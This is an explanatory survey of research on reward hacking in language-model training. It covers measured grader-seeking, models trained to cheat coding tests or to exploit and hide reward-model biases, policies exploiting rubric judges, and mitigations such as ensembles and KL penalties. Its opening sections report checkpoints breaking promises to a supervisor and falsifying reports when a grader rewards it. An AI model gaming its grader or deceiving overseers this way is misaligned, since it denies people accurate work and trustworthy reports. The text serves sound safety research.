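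The researchers checked the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified all three correctly on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that it had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap was 86 points for one, compared with 33 for the same model without that training, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2.

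The main test used four checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's influence over coding style grew during the run, while results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main task sets, but results on the other two were mixed.

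The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish the work without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
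|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before it had read any of the documents, so the 87% is close to its normal behavior. The change was in how readily it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that behavior can come to depend on beliefs about grading, but it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training many times to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model would be hard to interpret. A large gap wouldn't explain why a model follows its grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are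 at least as plausible and carry different risks.

The grader in these documents was also an automatic code grader, not a reward model fitted to human preferences. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) provide the closest example for preference models. They released a language model that they had deliberately trained to exploit known biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. This shows that a language model can learn such a strategy, but ordinary preference training may never produce it.

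## Reward models that write out a judgment

A scalar reward model doesn't record why it gave a response its score. A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next token, so it can read a prompt and one or more responses and write a verdict, sometimes after reasoning about the choice. Developers hope that a model that reasons first will check claims and be less influenced by length or formatting.

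### Training a judge on preference pairs

The simpler method is supervised fine-tuning on the verdict alone. The judge reads a prompt with two responses, labeled A and B, and learns to output the letter of the preferred one. As in the Bradley-Terry loss, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the labeler's choice, but the judge never scores the responses separately. Because it reads them together, its choice can depend on which comes first, and its preferences across pairs can form cycles.

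Preference pairs contain no reasoning to imitate, so judges that reason before giving a verdict are often trained by reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained its judge with GRPO. For each pair, the judge wrote eight passages of reasoning, each ending in a verdict. A passage earned 1 if its verdict was correct and 0 if it was wrong, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. If six of the eight verdicts are correct, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then reinforces each passage that reached a correct verdict with a weight of 0.58 and discourages each one that reached a wrong verdict with a weight of 1.73.

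This raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. Training the judge to imitate the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy only to 64.7%.

The researchers also doubled the reward for correct verdicts when the judge was usually right whichever order the two responses appeared in. The bonus had almost no effect, because doubling every correct reward in a group also doubles the average and the standard deviation, which leaves the weights unchanged.

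### Rewarding good reasons

A judge that guesses picks the better of two responses half the time, so a reward for correct verdicts can reinforce bad reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, added a reward for the quality of the written critique. They used 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with critiques by people. From these critiques, a helper model learned to list one to five points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper compared the judge's critique with the list. If the critique covers m points correctly, leaves out u and misstates e, its quality is

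q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A correct verdict earned 1 + 0.5q, where q is the quality of the critique, and a wrong one earned 0. A critique that covers two points, omits one and misstates one has a quality of 4/7, or 0.57, so a correct verdict with that critique would earn 1.29. Good reasons couldn't make up for a wrong choice, because a wrong verdict earned 0 whatever its critique and every correct verdict earned at least 1.

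When all eight verdicts on a pair are wrong, their rewards are equal and GRPO provides no training signal. The judge then revised one of its critiques using the list of points, without seeing the correct answer. If the revision led to the correct verdict, it replaced the original critique.

A 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge rewarded for both correct verdicts and critique quality averaged 70.3 on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 67.4 for a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts. Removing the reward for critique quality raised the share of correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%. A GPT model assessed reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones.

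Li and colleagues also used the Gemma judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, the policy's score fell from 84.8 to 83.7 with the judge rewarded only for verdicts and rose to 87.1 with the EnGRICH judge. On Arena-Hard v2, its score rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the verdict-only reward and to 21.4 with EnGRICH. The experiment didn't include a judge that gave a verdict without a critique, so it doesn't show whether written critiques help.

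### Turning verdicts into a training signal

Online DPO can use pairwise verdicts directly. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt, the judge picks one, and the result becomes a new preference pair for the DPO loss. Raychev and colleagues had the judge compare each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the two verdicts conflicted.

GRPO needs a number for every response in a group. One way to get these numbers is to have a judge compare every pair of responses, then reward each response by its rank. With four responses, the judge makes six comparisons, and if its choices are consistent, the responses win three, two, one and none. Raychev and colleagues cite *RRC* (2026) as an example of a method that derives GRPO rewards from rankings. The number of comparisons grows quickly with group size, to 28 for eight responses and 120 for 16.

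A knockout tournament takes fewer comparisons when only the best responses matter. To test how useful their judges' critiques were for editing, Li and colleagues chose the best two of eight responses this way. They found the winner in seven comparisons. The runner-up had to be one of the three responses that lost directly to the winner, so they needed only two more comparisons to find it.

A judge can also write a score for each response. DeepSeek-GRM (2025), a generative reward model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes its own principles for judging the responses, uses them to critique the responses, and combines the results of several samples. Combining samples makes coarse scores finer. If three samples give one response 7, 8 and 6 and another 7, 6 and 6, the totals are 21 and 19, although the two responses tie in the first sample.

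### Reasoning judges were more accurate but usually trained worse policies

Raychev and colleagues tested whether training with the more accurate kind of judge also produces better policies. They chose creative writing, where no program can check the answer. For their gold judge, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories for the same prompt had received more votes. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

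The gold judge then labeled nearly 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those labels. At each of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they used supervised fine-tuning to train one judge to output only a verdict, and GRPO to train another to reason before giving its verdict. The reasoning judge matched the gold labels more often at every size.

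The researchers used these judges to train policies with online DPO for about 460 steps. The gold judge compared saved versions of the policies, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. A 100-point Elo lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table shows the Elo lead of the best version trained with a verdict-only judge over the best one trained with a reasoning judge of the same size.

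| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Verdict-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
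| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The verdict-only judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval lies entirely above zero. Its average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons. Each line in the table comes from one training run per judge, so repeating the training could give a different gap.

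Policies trained with reasoning judges also got worse faster after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In a separate comparison with its own rating scale, the gold judge's rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the training judge's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

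Accuracy was also an unreliable guide to when to stop training a judge. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. Training with the 79.2% version produced a better policy than training with the final version. This is a single comparison, but it fits other evidence that an accurate reward model can still produce a weak policy.

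### Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy

With a 4-billion-parameter policy and verdict-only judges, the five best saved versions averaged a rating of 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Reasoning judges also improved with size, but less steadily, with the average falling from 1,488 at 8 billion parameters to 1,437 at 14 billion.

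The better way to split a fixed number of parameters between policy and judge depended on the kind of judge. With verdict-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1,645, against 1,513 for the reverse. With reasoning judges, the smaller policy and larger judge did better, scoring 1,488 against 1,402. When trained with a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. Larger policies may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

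Loosening the constraint on the policy did not worsen results within the range tested. With a verdict-only judge, lowering the DPO coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122.

### What could explain the reversal

The judges' accuracy was measured on stories written by people, but during training they had to compare stories written by a changing policy. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning that leads to the right label on human stories may be less reliable on the policy's stories, particularly because GRPO rewarded only the verdict. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the results don't show that reasoning itself caused the harm.

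The gold judge could have caused part of the reversal, because it was a verdict-only Qwen3 model like the judges that did better and may have shared their biases. To check, the researchers had a much larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the best policies in two of the settings. It chose the story from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%). This is compatible with a modest advantage for either kind of judge.

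High gold ratings also coincided with repetitive writing. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the best verdict-only policy's stories had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time has no information about how the policy's other stories begin, so it can't penalize the repetition.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a more accurate judge can be worse to train with. It is weak evidence that training with verdict-only judges leads to better stories, because it covers one model family and one kind of writing, and no people rated the policies' stories.

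### Judges that score against written criteria

When a developer uses a rubric instead of pairwise choices, the judge can mark each weighted criterion as met or not. The reward is then the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For example, if three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first two, its reward is 0.8.

Such a reward is often not learned from human preferences. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, but expert rubrics are expensive. Many training sets use criteria that a language model wrote, and the judge is often a general-purpose model that was not trained on preference pairs. The policy can still exploit both the judge's mistakes and gaps in the criteria.

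Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on medical and science questions, using automatically generated rubrics. One training judge was the cheap but error-prone GPT-4o-mini, and the other was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses on the same criteria but was not used in training.

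Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They defined the exploitation rate as

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Late in training, the whole panel therefore rejected most of the credit the policy gained. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise with GPT-4o-mini, so a more capable policy did not solve the problem.

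HealthBench scores agreed with the panel's judgments. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept its gains to the end.

The panel can be wrong too. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. Some of the credits counted as exploitation under the stronger judge may therefore be mistakes by the panel.

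### What the policies exploited

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 undeserved credits by the kind of mistake the training judge made. The examples in the table are invented.

| Mistake by the training judge | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a drug's dose and how often to take it, but the answer gives only the dose |
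| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for advice to see a doctor, but the answer only describes the symptoms as serious |
| Accepting a related idea | 29.4% | The criterion asks about type 2 diabetes, but the answer discusses diabetes in general |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policies apparently produced more of the vague, broad answers that had worked from the start, rather than moving on to new kinds of exploit.

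Grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They put the criteria in the policy's prompt, which gave much better answers, then measured how much less likely the policy was to produce those same answers without the criteria. The difference shrank while the policy was improving. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward was still rising.

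### Judges with planted biases

A real judge has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a bad behavior in the trained model. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced one known bias at a time. They added 0.5 to the rubric score whenever a response contained a chosen feature: particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a certain format. They tested all four features on two sets of prompts, one for instruction following and one for medical advice.

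The 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It exploited a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good responses early in training. On instruction following, for example, it began exploiting the favored words at step 116. Self-praise was much less common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, and the policy began exploiting that bias only at step 478. Ordinary training seems to make a feature more common when it accompanies good responses, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus and learn from it.

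The planted bias sometimes lowered scores substantially. Training on medical prompts raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. Such a loss may not show up on a general benchmark. When the policy learned self-praise on the instruction-following prompts, it scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 without the bias, yet its Arena-Hard score was slightly higher.

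### Gaps in the criteria

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model reference panel compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

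On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it can go wrong.

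The instructions for judging without rubrics may have widened the gap, because they told the panel to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. But the original model's advantage is large, and the policy's gains on HealthBench don't contradict it, because about three-quarters of the weight in that benchmark's criteria also goes to what a response contains.

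*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a gap in a rubric. A language model that sees only a question about the capital of France may write a single criterion, that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia then gets full marks.

The method looks for gaps in the criteria before training starts. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, and another confirms that the flaw is real. A third revises the criteria, and the revision is kept only if it lowers the flawed response's score and a reviewing model approves it. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

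The repaired rubrics picked the better response in 77.1% of comparisons, averaged over nine test sets, up from 70.1% for the unrepaired ones. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. In one set of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so longer lists don't explain the gain. Other language models confirmed the flaws and judged the policies, so the method can miss any fault those models overlook.

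### Dropping criteria at random

If the rubric is fixed, a policy can use the same shortcut to earn reward at every training step. For example, opening each answer with a tidy summary can meet a criterion such as "well-organized" on thousands of prompts, whatever the rest of the answer contains. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such shortcuts less dependable by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each step. At least three criteria remain, and all 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same ones, so their rewards stay comparable.

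On average, dropping criteria doesn't change which responses training favors, but it adds more noise when a response's advantage depends on a single criterion. Suppose one response beats the group by 4 points on one heavily weighted criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both responses keep an average lead of 2 points. The standard deviation of that lead is 2 points for the first response and 1 for the second, so the reward is steadier for the response that does well on several criteria. Yang and colleagues present this as a motivation for the method, not as a proven explanation of its results.

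They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. Both judges graded the policies on benchmarks outside the training data. The table gives gold scores in percent, first at their peak without dropout and then averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, about 30% dropped | Late, about 50% dropped |
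|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Late in training, dropout raised the gold score by up to 7 points, with little effect on the reward for the full rubric. It slowed the decline in the gold score but didn't stop it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In every row, the late score with dropout is below the peak without it, so stopping training at that peak would have helped more. Finding the peak requires regular checks with a better judge, but dropout needs no extra judging.

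In medicine, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria left the 8-billion-parameter policy's late score at least as high as without dropout, but dropping 60% lowered it by 0.5 points, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also lowered the late score, to 27.0 from 28.2 with the ordinary rubric.

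Random dropping works less well when several criteria reward nearly the same thing. If two criteria both reward a summary and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the reward for a summary disappears only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a unit, so the reward for a summary disappears 50% of the time. This improved late gold scores further in both subjects and at all three sizes, although each condition had only one training run.

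## Methods that limit exploitation

To keep a policy from exploiting its reward model, a developer can restrict how the policy changes, make the score harder to inflate, or collect new labels as the policy's responses change. Most tests of these methods use a stronger reward model or a language model, rather than people, to judge the results.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual restriction is the KL penalty. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it affected gold reward much as stopping training early did. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested such a penalty with noisy labels. They flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, close to the rate at which human labelers disagree, and used PPO to train a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against single reward models. A KL coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization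 but also significantly limited the policy's final gold reward.

Early stopping works only if the developer can tell when quality peaks. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested early stopping on two tasks whose outputs no program can check. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. In each case, the same model served as both the policy and the proxy judge, and a stronger Claude model took the place of a human expert.

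Every 50 to 100 steps, the expert model scored the policy's responses, and the researchers stopped training once those scores began to fall. Training the policy directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. Early stopping achieved 8% of the gain from direct training on the stories and 39% on the plans.

The peak came at quite different points in different runs, so the step at which one run peaks doesn't reliably predict when the next will. Stopping late is also a problem, because the researchers found overoptimization hard to reverse.

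### Limits on how much reward counts

A KL penalty discourages every change to the policy, including useful ones. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) instead limits the reward when a policy is trained on several reward models at once. Each reward model has a threshold, beyond which higher scores no longer go with better quality, and an adjustable weight, which shrinks as the policy's average score approaches that threshold. If the threshold for a reward model that scores detail is 2, the policy gains from adding detail only until its average score reaches 2.

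Finding the thresholds requires some measure of true quality. The thresholds depend on which reward models the developer combines, because raising one score often changes another.

### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

Robust optimization assumes that the scores may be wrong by some total amount, δ, and guards against the most damaging errors of that size. The standard version chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this makes policies too cautious. Their method minimizes worst-case regret, where regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for the same set of plausible rewards.

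Suppose a reward model gives three responses scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the scores may be wrong by a total of 2 points. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Probability of each response | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Best worst-case reward | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Least worst-case regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

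A policy that always gives the top response earns nothing if that response's score is 2 points too high. An even split between the top two is safer, because an error in one score affects only half of what the policy writes. But an even split doesn't favor the higher-scoring response, and it loses 1.5 points if the top response is really worth 4. The 75–25 split never loses more than 0.75 points.

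Wang and colleagues proved that the regret-based policy gets at least as much true reward as the policy that maximizes worst-case reward, provided the reward model ranks the responses correctly.

A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to calculate such probabilities directly. The practical version samples a group of responses, as GRPO does, and adds a bonus to each score:

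training reward = r(x, y) + δ · w(y)

The weights w(y) are proportional to exp[(r(x, y) − δ · π(y|x))/τ] and add up to one. The setting τ controls how evenly they are spread. If two responses have the same score, the one the policy is less likely to write gets the larger weight, which keeps the policy from settling on a single answer too soon. The coefficient δ grows with the KL divergence from the initial policy, since the reward model is probably less reliable on unfamiliar text. The method has no separate KL penalty.

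They tested the method on a Qwen2.5 policy with 0.5 billion parameters, using a proxy that agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's highest gain in gold reward over the initial policy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Ensemble, variance-penalized | 1.00 | 36 |
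| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |

Preparing for the worst-case reward gave worse results than taking no precautions. The regret method did better than GRPO, but its advantage depended on implementation details. A version that gave the whole bonus to one response in each group reached only 1.17. The researchers also used the gold model to set the initial δ and tune other settings. A developer without a gold model would need human labels instead.

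### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement between the models.

| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 6, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Response B | 3, 2.5, 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.42 |

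The mean ranks response A higher because one reward model gives it a very high score. The minimum and the variance-penalized mean rank response B higher because all three models rate it fairly well. If the high score is a mistake, a policy trained on the mean can still exploit it.

Taking the minimum score requires no tuning, but it can be too conservative, because a single model that underrates a good response gives that response a low final score. The variance penalty is more flexible, but the right λ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance.

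Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models. In the main experiments, each model had 44 million parameters and learned from a 7-billion-parameter gold model's labels on 46,000 prompts. With best-of-n at 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Gold reward never declined when the models' scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalizing variance, but it did decline with noisy labels when the scores were averaged.

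Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum or penalizing variance reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward.

Disagreement between members helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when training penalized that variance. The policy trained on the mean was apparently moving toward responses that only some members overrated. Ensembles of four and five members worked about equally well, and ensembles of three were noticeably worse. Ensembles also helped when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the policy.

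### Why ensemble members share errors

The five members had the same pretraining and learned from the same preference pairs. They differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data, so they probably shared many errors.

Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, half of it common to all members and half independent. Averaging five members reduces the independent part from 0.5 to 0.1 but leaves the common part at 0.5, for a total of 0.6. With 100 members the total is still 0.505. Taking the minimum or penalizing variance can't remove the common part either. If all three reward models in the example overrated a padded response, with scores of 6, 5.5 and 5, it would rank above both A and B under every rule.

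*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models whose members had separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Separate pretraining worked better, but neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member. Separate pretraining also takes far more compute, and it can't correct a bias in the labels that all the members learn from.

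Ensembles did less well in two later experiments. In Wang and colleagues' tests, both ensembles peaked lower than plain GRPO or PPO. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, training on the lower of two proxies' scores gave a lower win rate than training on one proxy alone.

Part of the difference may come from how the studies measured success. Coste and colleagues looked at gold reward after a fixed, fairly long period of optimization, when some policies were already exploiting errors in single reward models. Wang and colleagues looked at the best point in each run. An ensemble's cautious scoring helps most after that point, so ensembles may be more useful to developers who can't tell when to stop.

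### Averaging weights instead of scores

Scoring every response with five reward models takes about five times as much compute and memory as scoring it with one. *WARM* (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaging their parameters. Only the resulting model has to run during training.

For reward models that share the same fixed features φ and differ only in their output weights η, averaging weights is exactly the same as averaging scores:

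½(η₁ + η₂) · φ(x, y) = ½(r₁(x, y) + r₂(x, y))

In a full network, averaging the weights of several reward models only approximates averaging their scores, and the approximation holds only if the models have stayed fairly close to a common starting point. Weight averaging therefore needs shared pretraining, which also leads ensemble members to make some of the same errors. It also produces a single score, so there is no lowest score to select and no disagreement between models to penalize.

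### Length penalties

When a developer knows which shortcut the policy is likely to use, a direct penalty needs far fewer resources. In the last stage of the Rufus-Air recipe, Chang and colleagues trained with an open 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and a linear penalty on overlong responses. They applied the penalty only to responses with positive scores, possibly because a penalty that shrinks scores toward zero would help bad responses. Halving a score of −4, for example, raises it to −2.

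However, the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary. This reward model gave the responses people preferred an average score of −4.23 in the dataset that supplied the training prompts and 17.06 in another. A penalty on positive scores could therefore apply to most responses in one dataset and few in the other. The policy's own responses may score quite differently from those in either dataset, so it is unclear how often the penalty applied in practice.

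This stage raised the policy's win rate on the hard-prompt part of Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1%. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points. The team reports no comparable run without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a length penalty led to a lower win rate than training without one. A length penalty also doesn't stop a policy from gaining reward through formatting or a confident tone.

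### Reward models that estimate uncertainty

A single reward model can also estimate how uncertain its score is. The model by Fang and colleagues, which learns from preference pairs and two quality labels per response, outputs a mean reward and a standard deviation. A developer can then score responses by a low quantile of the estimated distribution:

quantile reward = mean + z · standard deviation

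Here z is the bell-curve value for the chosen quantile, such as −1.28 for the 10th percentile. At that percentile, a response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.72, while one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 1.12 and ranks higher despite its lower mean. In best-of-n tests with a 1-billion-parameter policy, lower quantiles led to higher gold rewards.

Without the two quality labels, the estimated standard deviation was strongly correlated with the mean, so it added little information. In PPO training, a reward model of this kind without the labels quickly led to reward hacking, while the versions with them remained stable. With only half of the quality labels available, the method costs less and still beat nearly all the alternatives on RewardBench.

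*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes how the reward model combines its internal features. An ordinary reward is a weighted sum in which features and weights can be positive or negative. In the Bayesian version, neither can be negative, and both follow probability distributions that favor values near zero. As a result, each response activates only a few features, and features that don't help across the dataset get weights close to zero.

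The method greatly reduced length bias, although it was not designed to target length. On RM-Bench comparisons where the worse response is longer and more elaborately formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary reward model. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 pairs, the method raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 68.8% to 74.2%, compared with 69.9% for an ensemble. It also helped when the researchers deliberately mislabeled up to 40% of the training pairs. It helped an already strong reward model much less, raising an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's RewardBench score from 93.1 to 93.6.

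The evidence from policy training is mixed. The researchers used the new reward model in PPO with two Llama-based policies and tested them on eight benchmarks. For each policy, five scores rose and three fell. The largest change was on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where one policy's score rose from 32.6% to 72.0%. PPO on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so a change in how it presented its answers may explain much of the increase.

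Two human experts also compared this policy's responses with those of its starting model on 50 prompts. On average, they preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original 31%, and judged the rest to be ties. One expert preferred the original in 42% of cases, and the other in only 20%. The comparison suggests that the training helped, but it didn't include a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, so it can't show that the Bayesian version reduced reward hacking.

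### Retraining on fresh labels

All these methods still rely on labels collected before training began. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict the benefit of refitting the reward model on labels for the policy's new responses. In one round of training that covers a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, gold reward rises by d · (a − b · log d). If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a new reward model each time, the total is

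k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d) + b · d · log k

Retraining therefore adds b · d · log k to the gold reward. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 3, one round raises gold reward by 1.35. Four rounds (k = 4) covering the same total distance raise it by 3.43, which is 2.08 more. Retraining doesn't change a, so it doesn't reduce the part of the gap that Gao and colleagues link to simple noise in the scores.

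The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same across rounds, so each new reward model must be as reliable around the current policy as the first was around the initial policy. If a developer splits a fixed number of labels between the rounds and doesn't reuse labels from earlier rounds, each reward model learns from fewer comparisons and b will probably rise.

The prediction also depends on the distances adding up, as they do when the policy keeps moving in roughly the same direction. It can hold only up to some number of rounds, because the formula breaks down at very short distances. With 1,000 rounds, the formula gives an implausible extra 10.4 points.

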